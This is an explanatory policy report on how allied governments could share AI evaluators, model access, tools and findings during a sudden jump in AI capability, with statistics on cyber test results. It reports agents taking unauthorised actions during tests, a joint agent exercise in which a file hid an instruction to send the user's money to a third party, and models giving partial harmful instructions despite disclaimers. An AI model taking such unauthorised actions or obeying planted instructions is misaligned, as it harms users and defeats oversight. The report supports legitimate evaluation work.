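# Lending AI evaluators between allied governments during a capability crisis

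## Who tests frontier AI models for governments

Several governments employ specialists, usually called evaluators, who test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Few governments have many of them. When a model turns out to be far more capable than expected, a government that lacks evaluators or access to the model could ask an ally for help. The ally might send people, help it gain access, or share its tools and findings. The government that asks for help is the borrowing government, and the ally that provides it is the lending government. Often a third government also has a say, the home government of the country where the model's developer is based.

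Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so a model loses that status as newer ones surpass it. PBS named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as US-based companies sometimes called "frontier labs" because they build the most advanced systems.

### What an evaluation involves

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or how well its safeguards hold, in an area relevant to serious harm. Pre-deployment testing is evaluation done before a model's release, while the developer can still strengthen safeguards or postpone the launch.

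*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, is one of the fuller public accounts of how a government tests frontier models. It describes early practice, as it predates the institute's change of name from AI Safety Institute in February 2025. The institute (AISI under both names) concentrated on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones. It tested whether they could help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, whether they could act autonomously, how they might affect society, such as through manipulation, and how strong their safeguards were.

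The cheapest tests are automated. Software gives the model a set of questions and tasks, and another language model grades the answers against rubrics written by subject experts. Agent evaluations give the model tools and a job with many steps. In a "capture the flag" task, for instance, the model has to find an item hidden in a target computer system. In red teaming, human experts try to get dangerous help from the model. The slowest method is the human uplift study, which compares how well people perform with the model against how well others perform with only existing tools, such as internet search.

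All of this takes computing power, as well as chemists, biologists and security specialists to write the questions, grade the hard answers and do the red teaming. It also takes access that ordinary customers may not have. To find out the most a model can do for a determined user, evaluators train it further on narrow tasks, build software around it and try to get past its safeguards. With a closed model, which runs on the developer's own servers, at least the further training needs the developer's cooperation. Test sets are hard to assemble because each one should correspond to a realistic route to harm. AISI noted that working out those routes often requires highly sensitive information about threats. Unlike governments, university laboratories usually lack this information.

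AISI did not think the science mature enough to certify a model as safe. It described evaluations as a snapshot, and warned against strong conclusions from automated tests alone. Its answer to tight deadlines was a system of tiers:

| Tier | What evaluators do | Time for the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days (one to two weeks with checking and reporting) |
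| Standard | Tailored attempts to draw out abilities, some expert red teaming | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full red teaming, possibly human uplift studies | Several weeks |

A worrying result in one tier triggers the next. AISI also reserved the slowest tier for significant jumps in capability, but a sudden jump is when a government is likely to want an answer fastest. The institute described the tiers as a pilot and an ideal, and its tools may have improved in the two years since, so the times are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

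### What makes a capability crisis

A capability crisis is a period of days or weeks in which a government must decide how to respond to an unexpected jump in what an AI system can do. It might warn banks and hospitals, ask the developer to hold the model back, or decide that the concern is exaggerated and do nothing.

In a capability crisis, officials lack an estimate of what a model would allow people to do, and the most direct way to get one is to test the model. There may be no intruder and no victim. In a cyberattack, someone has broken in, and responders have to find the intruder, close the hole and restore the systems. The two can overlap if an attack is the first sign that a model has some new ability. An ordinary model release differs from a capability crisis because it is expected. The developer gives notice, evaluators run a familiar set of tests, the model scores somewhat higher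 than the last one, and ministers have no urgent decisions to make.

The European Union came close to a capability crisis in the spring of 2026 over Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. LaCasse reported in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that officials had talked to Anthropic but had not obtained access. Lucilla Sioli, who directs the European Commission's AI Office, told a parliamentary committee in May that the model had "significant capabilities" and that others would soon have them too. Hans de Vries, formerly on the management board of the EU's cybersecurity agency, told the same hearing that frontier AI was not "security's doomsday" and that companies were already patching their systems with the help of less sophisticated models. The two largely agreed on the facts but differed on how much the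 jump in capability mattered, and the EU institutions had to weigh that without being able to test the model themselves.

### Britain: many testers, no power to compel

The UK government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI), which is now part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, in November 2023. AISI says it has over 100 technical staff, including senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it advertises "priority access to top models" to recruits. Headcounts for its counterparts abroad are hard to find.

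That access depends on developers' consent. In the opinion piece *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out that AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and that only legislation could change this. They credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment tests and with drawing strong technical people into government for less than the private sector pays. Both achievements help explain why developers have cooperated, because a company that gives AISI access gets competent criticism for free. But cooperation can break down for reasons unrelated to the quality of the testing, as it did for 17 days in the autumn of 2026, when the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the British.

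The developer's consent matters much less for open-weight models, which anyone can download. AISI recently tested two Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found their cyber abilities similar to those of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. So a government that cannot access a closed model today can probably test a comparable open-weight one, at least in cyber, within about half a year, but that is far too late in a capability crisis.

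### The United States: a small centre close to the White House

The American counterpart is a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this change as a shift of emphasis away from safety. The unit was renamed again after an order of 29 September 2026, which replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The administration prefers "super intelligence", and the unit is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

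CAISSI obtains models by agreement, much as AISI does. The law firm DWT (2026) notes that CAISSI has voluntary arrangements with major developers to examine models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before release. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it is industry's main point of contact for testing and is in charge of unclassified evaluations that bear on national security. Its remit also covers assessing foreign systems and representing US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, but includes no duty to help allies with testing.

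The US centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carried Associated Press reporting. One director arrived in April and lost the job within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. The same report says that the centre has stopped publishing its research and that Congress began asking why in August. The claim about publishing is slightly overstated, since NIST lists a CAISSI draft on measuring how much AI adds to human abilities, open for comment until February 2027, and new guidance on handling incidents during training and testing. But an ally in a hurry would care more about findings on particular models than about guidance for testers.

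In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. By 8 November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could mute findings that the industry dislikes, while others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and attention. Either way, a foreign government that asks CAISSI for help should probably treat its request as one to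 the White House.

CAISI's budget understates the United States' testing capacity because the centre draws on experts from other agencies. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes the TRAINS taskforce, which brings in experts from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health and the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence service. Specialists such as nuclear experts and codebreakers stay with their own agencies and help with tests that need their expertise, so the government is lending evaluators between its own agencies.

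### The order of 2 June 2026 and its 30 days

The US government gained a second route to the models in the summer of 2026. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a review of the most capable models. The NSA helps to build a classified set of benchmarks for cyber ability, and its director decides which models score high enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then choose to give the government early access to those models, but the order may not be read as authority for compulsory licensing or preclearance.

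Under the order, the government's early access lasts for up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Trusted partners are outside organisations that the government helps to choose and that get a model early, chiefly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads the clause the same way, but accounts of the order often get the end point wrong. For example, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, says developers submit models for review before releasing them to the public. It adds that an earlier draft allowed 90 days.

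Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer could offer ten. If the public release comes well after the trusted partners get the model, officials have more than a month before the general public can use it. If a developer skips the trusted partners and releases to everyone at once, the wording leaves it unclear when the 30 days would end. The working rules may settle this. The White House finalised them in August, but they were still not public when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared on 10 September.

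The order does not mention foreign governments, and the Federation of American Scientists points out that it contains no criteria for who qualifies as a trusted partner, so it is unclear whether an allied body like AISI could become one. The Federation also objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and applies it, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the standards, and accepts that this would take some time and money. Because the benchmarks are classified, an ally told whether a model has crossed the threshold has little means of checking the verdict. The benchmarks also cover only cyber ability, so the review is not designed to catch a surprise in biology. That work would fall to CAISI's voluntary agreements.

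### The EU's AI Office and the smaller institutes

Unlike Britain, the EU has given its testing body legal powers. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and its enforcement powers were due to start on 2 August 2026. During the Mythos dispute, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that from August the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed," access to the model. Until then the office depended on persuasion. It had more success with a competitor, OpenAI, which wrote to the Commission in May to offer access to a new model with similar cyber abilities.

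It is unclear whether the office can make good use of a model. LaCasse cites an April report that officials inside the office considered it understaffed and too low in the EU hierarchy to respond to a major crisis. The August powers address only part of that complaint, because they can give the office access to a model but not the staff to red-team it.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up bodies similar to AISI, often with British help. Many of these bodies meet in an International Network founded in November 2024. Several national institutes already run their tests on Inspect, AISI's free evaluation software, which should make it easier for an evaluator from one institute to work at another.

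### American developers, British testers

The best-known Western frontier developers are American, so in a capability crisis the home government will usually be the United States. But the best-funded public testing body, AISI, is British. Budget figures reported by the Associated Press together imply that it receives around $80 million a year. The comparison is rough because it leaves out the NSA and the other agencies behind TRAINS, which may have many very good testers but keep much of their work secret.

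The United States and Britain could therefore help each other. The US government might want British evaluators when a model's capabilities surprise everyone and CAISI is short of people. The British government needs American companies, and increasingly the American government, to give it access to the model. A third ally with a small institute and no frontier developer of its own might have to ask Britain for evaluators and the United States for access.

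## What one government can lend another

A lending government can offer four things: people who can test a model, access to the model itself, tools for testing it, and findings from tests it has already run. The 2024 agreement between the British and American institutes covers most of these. AISI announced it as a deal to test models jointly, share research insights and model access, and "enable expert talent transfers". The American announcement was understandably more cautious about people, since they are the hardest of the four to spare. According to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, the two institutes would be "exploring personnel exchanges".

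### People

A borrowed evaluator might be a secondee, a liaison officer or a remote tester. The main difference is who gives the orders.

A secondee temporarily joins the borrower's staff and works under its direction. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 12.11.2008 laying down rules on the secondment* (2008) sets out typical terms. The expert's own government keeps paying the salary, but the expert may "neither seek nor take instructions" from anyone outside the Commission, which owns the work and alone approves the results. This arrangement suits a government that wants to run and control its own tests, but it is less suited to a crisis. Under the Commission's rules, a first secondment lasts at least six months. The lending employer can also recall the expert without notice if its "essential interests" require it, and a model that alarmed both governments would give it good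 reason to do so.

A liaison officer works in the borrower's building but reports to their own government. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/794 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) requires each member state to post at least one to Europol, the EU's police agency. National authorities instruct these officers to represent their country's interests, and the officers remain subject to its law. In a capability crisis, a liaison officer from AISI could quickly tell the borrower what AISI knows and whom to call. The officer would not run the borrower's tests, and the borrower should assume that the officer will report anything it says in front of them to the British government. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 5230.20* authorises separate programmes for foreign liaison officers and for exchange personnel. Keeping the jobs separate is sensible because neither government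 could fully trust an evaluator who took orders from one and reported to the other.

A remote tester stays in the lending country and runs the tests the borrower asks for, so one tester can split a day between two governments. But the tester needs access to the model from there, and the borrower has to explain its concerns, which may be secret. The borrower also learns less about testing than it would by working beside a secondee.

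### Model access

A lending government rarely owns the model, so it cannot hand over access directly. It can ask the developer to open an account for the ally, or put the ally's questions to the model through its own account. If it is also the home government, it may help most by dropping any objection to the ally's access.

The kind of account matters too. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI models with the cyber safeguards off. Testers with an ordinary account would probably have met refusals where AISI saw successful attacks, and might have concluded that the models were weaker than they are. Access without safeguards is also the most dangerous kind to lend, because anyone who stole the login could use a model skilled at cyberattacks to carry them out.

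### Tools

Tools include evaluation software, sets of questions, simulated networks and computing power. Software is the easiest to lend because the lender keeps its own copy. AISI offers its Inspect software for free, and in June 2026 it released more of its evaluation code as an "Engineering Playbook". Computing power is scarcer, but in the Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*, Britain promised to share its institute's priority access to a national computing resource with the Canadian institute for their joint research.

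The borrower still needs people to run the tools and a model to run them on. The lender's main risk is a leak. Questions about biological or chemical weapons can point to realistic routes to harm, and if test questions end up in a developer's training data, later models may score well because they have seen the answers. Tools also go out of date. When AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* in April 2026, it was already planning harder simulated networks, because undefended ones would soon no longer distinguish between the best models.

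### Findings

Findings are the quickest thing to lend, and a lender can choose how much detail to include:

| Form | What the borrower gets | What the borrower needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Advice to act, with few reasons | Trust in the lender | A false alarm that it cannot check |
| Summary judgement | A conclusion about what the model can do | Trust in the lender's methods | Ministers read more into the wording than the tests support |
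| Scores | Success rates, numbers of runs, budgets | Someone who can read statistics | The numbers travel without their caveats |
| Full transcripts | A record of everything the model did | Experienced evaluators and secure storage | A leak exposes attack methods and the design of the test |

British officials produced the first three within weeks of Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In *AI cyber threats*, an open letter dated 15 April, the ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned business leaders that AI models were learning to do work that "previously required rare expertise". The letter also included AISI's summary judgement, quoted in Wiggin's *Government publishes open letter to businesses*, that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model. AISI published scores the same month. The ministers were writing to British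 companies, but any ally could read the letter and the scores.

Transcripts are much harder to share, because the transcript of a successful attack is close to a set of instructions for one. But sometimes the borrower needs them, because it can't tell from a success rate whether a model broke the rules on its way to a correct answer. In August 2026 AISI's testers caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in the lab, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

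### Three completed attacks in ten attempts

AISI's April report shows how much an ally could learn from scores alone. The institute gave Mythos Preview a simulated corporate network to attack, called "The Last Ones". AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete the attack's 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. The attacker has to scout the network, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and then extract sensitive data from a protected database. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

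Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. On separate expert-level "capture the flag" tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

Ten attempts are few, so luck could have moved the result a long way. Suppose the model has a fixed chance $p$ of finishing on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from the value of $p$ at which three or more successes would be a 2.5% fluke to the value at which three or fewer would be:

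$$\sum_{k=3}^{10}\binom{10}{k}p_L^k(1-p_L)^{10-k}=0.025 \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{10}{k}p_U^k(1-p_U)^{10-k}=0.025$$

The solutions are $p_L \approx 6.7\%$ and $p_U \approx 65.2\%$. Wilson's method, a common approximation, gives a slightly narrower range of 10.8% to 60.3%. Both ranges are wide, so 30% is a very loose estimate of the true rate.

Whether this matters depends on the decision. An attacker who can retry unnoticed needs $\ln 0.05/\ln(1-p)$ attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. That is 44 attempts at the bottom of the interval, nine at 30% and three at the top. A government deciding whether to tell hospitals to patch their systems would probably give the same advice in all three cases. But its estimate of how many attacks to expect next month could be wrong by a factor of ten from this uncertainty alone.

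An ally without access to the model could safely conclude that Mythos Preview can take over a small, weakly defended network once it has a way in. It did so in three complete runs, which is enough evidence whatever the exact success rate. The ally could also conclude that a determined user might get more out of the model than AISI did, because performance was still rising when the runs reached their token limit.

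The completions alone are weak evidence that Mythos Preview was better than Opus 4.6, which also had ten attempts at the full budget and completed none. If the two models were equally good and three of the twenty attempts succeeded, all three would be Mythos Preview's by chance about 10.5% of the time. The average step counts, 22 for Mythos Preview and 16 for Opus 4.6, are probably better evidence. To check how much better, an ally would need the step count for every run, which AISI's summary does not list.

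The simulated network had no active defenders, lacked defensive software that real networks often have, and imposed no penalty for setting off alarms. Neither AISI nor an ally reading the report could therefore tell whether the model would beat a well-defended system. Because AISI explicitly directed the attacks, the results also do not show what the model would do unprompted. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which concerns industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT part. An ally worried about its power stations would therefore have learned little about the model's skill with industrial systems.

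Readers who get the scores second-hand may know even less. In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS used AISI's results to answer sceptics who suspected a publicity stunt. It repeated the averages and wrote that Mythos "trounces the next best", but didn't mention that the tests had no defenders. An official who read only that account could easily overrate the danger. The outside confirmation was still valuable, because AISI had no product to sell and it was unclear at the time whether the EU's AI Office had access to Mythos at all.

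The scores were also soon out of date. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. The interval for six in ten is about 26% to 88%, which overlaps heavily with the earlier one, so the apparent doubling could be partly luck. But the new checkpoint also solved Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. An ally still relying on the April report would have been wrong about Cooling Tower even though the model's name had not changed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also matched the April result, finishing The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

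By December AISI had a much clearer result on a harder test, a simulated network called Zero Energy. The network has stronger security controls, and AISI did not plant a way in. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. That gives an interval of 73.5% to 100% for the success rate, so an ally would have much less reason to suspect luck. The ally would still have to ask how the model behaves with its safeguards on.

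### Six premises

The argument for lending evaluators in a capability crisis depends on six premises:

1. The borrowing government lacks testers.
2. An ally can spare some.
3. The home government permits the loan.
4. The developer agrees, or someone can compel it.
5. The findings reach the people who decide, and those people believe them.
6. All of this happens in time.

Even if each of the six premises is likely to hold, all six together may not be. If each had an 80% chance and they were independent, all six would hold only 26% of the time, or 53% of the time at 90% each. They are not really independent, though. For instance, a friendly home government makes the developer more likely to agree, which improves the odds somewhat.

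The premises also matter more for some loans than for others. Lending a secondee to test a closed model depends on all of them. If an ally has already published its findings, the testing is done and the permissions are in place, so the borrower's main concern is whether ministers see the findings in time and believe them.

### Do borrowers lack testers?

Many governments probably have too few testers. In April 2026 Anthropic signed a memorandum with Australia that includes sharing information about what its models can do, according to Digital Watch's *Australia and Anthropic deepen AI safety cooperation*. But in late May the Australian institute that would use this information was "currently being established", according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). Larger governments can be short of testers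 too. Officials in the EU's AI Office considered it understaffed, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher quoted by The Next Web, thinks AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart.

New institutes may reduce the problem, though hiring people who can red-team a frontier model takes much longer than founding an institute. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* lists Germany, Brazil, Israel and China among the countries that have founded one since the International Network began in 2024.

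A government might also rely on outside researchers instead of another government's testers. METR, a non-profit research group, measures how long a software task AI models can complete on their own. Its results imply that this length has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024, which is close to the 4.7 months that AISI, a government institute, estimated for cyber tasks in February 2026. METR's work is more useful for tracking the general trend than for assessing a particular threat, because it covers software engineering rather than attacks, and CEPA points out that national institutes can draw on security information that even the developers lack.

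Some governments have enough evaluators but lack access to the models they need to test. The Next Web, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without first giving it to Britain's AISI. More evaluators would not have solved that problem. Most allies do lack evaluators, but Britain, which has the most to lend, is more likely to need access to models.

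### When every ally needs help at once

The most serious objection to lending people is that a capability crisis raises demand for them everywhere at once. A flood in one country leaves rescue teams next door free to help, but a model that can break into hospital networks is a concern for every country. The potential lender's own ministers will want to keep its best people at home.

AISI illustrates the objection. After the Mythos evaluation, Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said that "many other countries" were extremely interested in learning from AISI, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The UK's agreement with Canada provides for secondments, and the one with Australia will "open the door to staff exchanges", according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Germany can expect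 "exchanges of knowledge and expertise", according to the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce's *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*. Including the United States, which also has an agreement, four allies could hope for help from the same team. If AISI split its 100 or so technical staff evenly across its roughly six subjects, each would have fewer than 20 people, and a cyber emergency would need mostly the cyber specialists.

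On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that hackers appeared to have had help from AI when they attacked the work and pensions ministry the previous week (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). AISI published its Zero Energy results the next day. If an ally alarmed by those results had asked Britain for a few cyber evaluators, it would have been competing for them with a government that had just been attacked.

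Allies with different specialisms can solve part of the problem. In a joint test of AI agents that Singapore led, the participants covered nine languages, including Kiswahili, Korean and Telugu. AISI records that several countries translated the tasks into their own languages and checked the results. The UK would struggle to find enough people to do all that itself. But in a cyber crisis most governments want the same cyber specialists, and language skills don't make up for a shortage of them. Specialisation helps more if allies divide the work. When a model gets much better at hacking, governments should ask whether it has also improved at biology, and AISI's biologists may be less busy that week than its network experts. They could test the model's biology skills for several countries while an ally with good cyber testers shared its results in return.

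A better option is for one team to serve several governments. If ten governments want to know whether a model can take over a weakly defended network, they do not need ten separate tests. AISI's findings on Mythos Preview were useful far beyond Britain, and it did not have to send anyone abroad. In September 2026 ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5, and the 27 member states could in principle use the results. However, The Next Web notes that getting access took months of talks, and Anthropic had already released a newer version.

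Allies that do have testers and access could benefit from needing to test at the same time, because they could pool their results. Suppose ten institutes each ran The Last Ones ten times with the same model version, software and token budget, and 30 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The 95% interval for the success rate would narrow from 7–65% to about 21–40%. No institute would have to lend staff, but all of them would have to use the same setup and agree to pool their scores.

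Shared findings cannot cover everything. A general test will not show whether a model can break into the particular software that a government's hospitals use, so someone has to investigate that separately. In a busy week, an ally might spare only a few hours of a remote tester's time for this. In a crisis that affects everyone, an ally can probably share findings and tools, but a borrower should not count on it to lend people.

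## The International Network and bilateral agreements

Governments already share testing tools and findings through the International Network and a growing set of bilateral agreements between institutes. These arrangements are for research in ordinary times. How useful they would be in a capability crisis depends on what their members have promised each other and practised together.

### A forum of ten members

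The Network grew out of the Seoul Statement of Intent, which governments issued at an AI summit in May 2024. Its members launched it in San Francisco that November. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* lists them as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, which became the first chair. The membership has not changed. Germany and Italy had also signed the Seoul Statement and were potential members, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), but in September 2024 the US government announced that Kenya would take the last place for the time being. Germany's National Security Council has since decided, on 8 June 2026, to set up a German institute, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*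 (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026).

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). They dropped the word "safety" from its name, as the British and American institutes had done with their own names earlier that year. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, Britain also became Network Coordinator. The new name fits the Network's work, since its members focus on how to measure AI systems well and have agreed much less about what to do when a measurement is alarming.

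The American government has been open about its aims for the group. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST wrote that its testing centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" and for high-quality measurement science. It also listed countering authoritarian influence among its aims. The United States remains involved, and the centre hosted the San Diego meeting, but an ally should not treat American membership as a promise of help.

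The Network appears to have no staff of its own. Its founders called it "a forum that brings together technical expertise from around the world", and left its governance and how often it would meet for later discussion. Neither the founding announcement nor the one from December 2025 mentions shared access to unreleased models, a secure channel for sensitive findings, or a duty to help a member in an emergency. Britain's job as coordinator is to help shape the science. A member could email its nine counterparts within minutes, which might be enough for a simple warning, but the members have not settled what such an email may contain. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a summary of the San Diego talks, includes what evaluators should share in its list of open questions.

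### The 2026 best-practice guide

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its first guide to best practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The guide explains how to choose a benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks), how to get the best performance from a model and how to find errors in the test itself.

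The guide leaves out red teaming, tests of AI agents, assessment by subject experts, human uplift studies and the interpretation of results. A minister in a capability crisis would want most of these. The alarming findings about Mythos Preview, for instance, came from letting the model act as an agent on a simulated network. A new institute that followed the guide could run a good multiple-choice test in biology, but it would need other instructions to run The Last Ones. The omissions are partly due to the guide's audience of outside evaluators who are just starting, and it refers them to existing protocols for testing agents. The members plan to turn to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

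Some members published essays alongside the guide, and two could help a government that has little time. Canada's institute argues for being as open as possible about methods while withholding dangerous test material and techniques for getting past safeguards. That is a reasonable starting rule for deciding which findings to share. France's institute advises teams that are short of time to start with the decision their work will inform and ask which results would change it. This would help an official who has three days to advise on a hospital warning, because it rules out many tests that are interesting but wouldn't affect the decision.

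### Three joint exercises

The members have published three joint testing exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in November 2024 on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone could download. They tested its academic knowledge, its command of several languages and its tendency to invent details when it should have relied on a supplied text. The main lesson was that small differences in method could change the results.

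An exercise on languages and cybersecurity followed in February 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore ran all the language tests, in ten languages, on its own platform, and the other institutes annotated and analysed the answers in their languages. In Kiswahili, which Kenya covered, models sometimes added a disclaimer but still gave part of the harmful instructions.

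The largest exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led a part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led a part on cyberattacks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains the design of Singapore's part. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as retrieving another person's chat history. Others were harmless, but the agent would come across a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a third party. In a few, the danger was that the agent would be careless, for example when posting a set of tweets, one of which contained a password.

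The tools were simulated, so nobody could lose real money. Two models acted as agents, and two others judged the record of each agent's actions. Human annotators then made their own judgements and could consult the AI judges' verdicts. The dataset had 79 tasks on fraud and 79 on leaks. Across the nine language versions, that makes 1,422 tasks, close to the total of about 1,500 in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

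### What a 57% pass rate means

The pass rate was the share of tasks on which the human annotators judged that an agent behaved safely. The larger agent's highest pass rate in any language was about 57%, and the smaller agent's was about 35%. In an earlier exercise, where models only had to hold a conversation, the highest pass rates were about 99%.

The better agent's 43% failure rate overstates how often it did something harmful, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or, in some tasks, if it could not work the tools. AISI also warns that the exercises used different models, topics and amounts of data. The drop from 99% is still large enough to suggest that a model's good behaviour in conversation is a poor guide to its behaviour as an agent. An ally that had received only the conversational scores would probably have underestimated the risk.

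With 158 tasks in each language, a pass rate of 57% has a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points, so the gap between the two agents' best results is probably real. Agents were slightly safer in English overall, with a pass rate of about 40%, but this was not true of every model and type of task. Differences of a few points between languages could easily be due to chance.

The AI judges were a bigger problem. One disagreed with the human annotators on about 23% of tasks and the other on about 28%. Suppose a judge passes $a$ tasks that humans would fail and fails $b$ tasks that humans would pass, out of $n$ tasks that both have classified. The gap between the two pass rates can be as large as the disagreement rate, but no larger:

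$$\left|\text{judge's pass rate}-\text{human pass rate}\right|=\frac{|a-b|}{n}\le\frac{a+b}{n}$$

A judge that disagrees with humans 23% of the time could give an agent that humans pass half the time a pass rate anywhere from 27% to 73%. The judges were more lenient than humans in most languages, so an institute that relied on them alone would tend to overstate how safe agents were.

Adan and colleagues point out that the automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's institute could check the Kiswahili verdicts, but the Network has no Indian member to do the same for Telugu and Hindi. In a crisis, a few hours of a native speaker's time from a small institute could be more useful than another set of automated scores from a large one.

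### Can one institute use another's numbers?

The cyber part of the agent exercise came closer to what allies would need to combine their results. The British, Australian and EU testers ran the same two open models on the same two public benchmarks. They agreed on ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt and the same temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Each institute then varied some settings.

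One model became less accurate as the temperature rose, while the other barely changed. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. The models ran into bugs in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. Those tasks were still solvable, but the bugs may have lowered the scores. An ally could not have learned this from the final percentages alone.

The finding about tokens also shows how quickly shared advice goes out of date. In April 2026 AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit in the exercise. An institute that had kept the 2025 limit would have badly underestimated the model. AISI had warned in 2025 that more capable models might need a higher limit, but that warning is easily lost when someone copies the settings into a new test.

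Two institutes can report different success rates for the same model without disagreeing about it. The Network's guide sensibly advises institutes to always grade answers the same way, but allows them to prompt models differently if they want to know the most each model can do, which is usually the aim in a capability crisis. A lending government should therefore send its grading rules and token limits along with its scores.

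Britain, Australia and the EU have also shown that institutes can agree on the common settings needed to pool their attempts. But they had no emergency deadline and were testing models that caused no alarm.

### Who ran the models

Adan and colleagues distinguish between contributing to a test and being able to run one. They coded each member's role in all three exercises and found that the institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. The division of work in the agent exercise was as follows:

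| Member | Ran models | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Yes | Led the part on fraud and leaks |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Led the part on cyberattacks |
| Australia | Yes | Translation, analysis of cyber transcripts |
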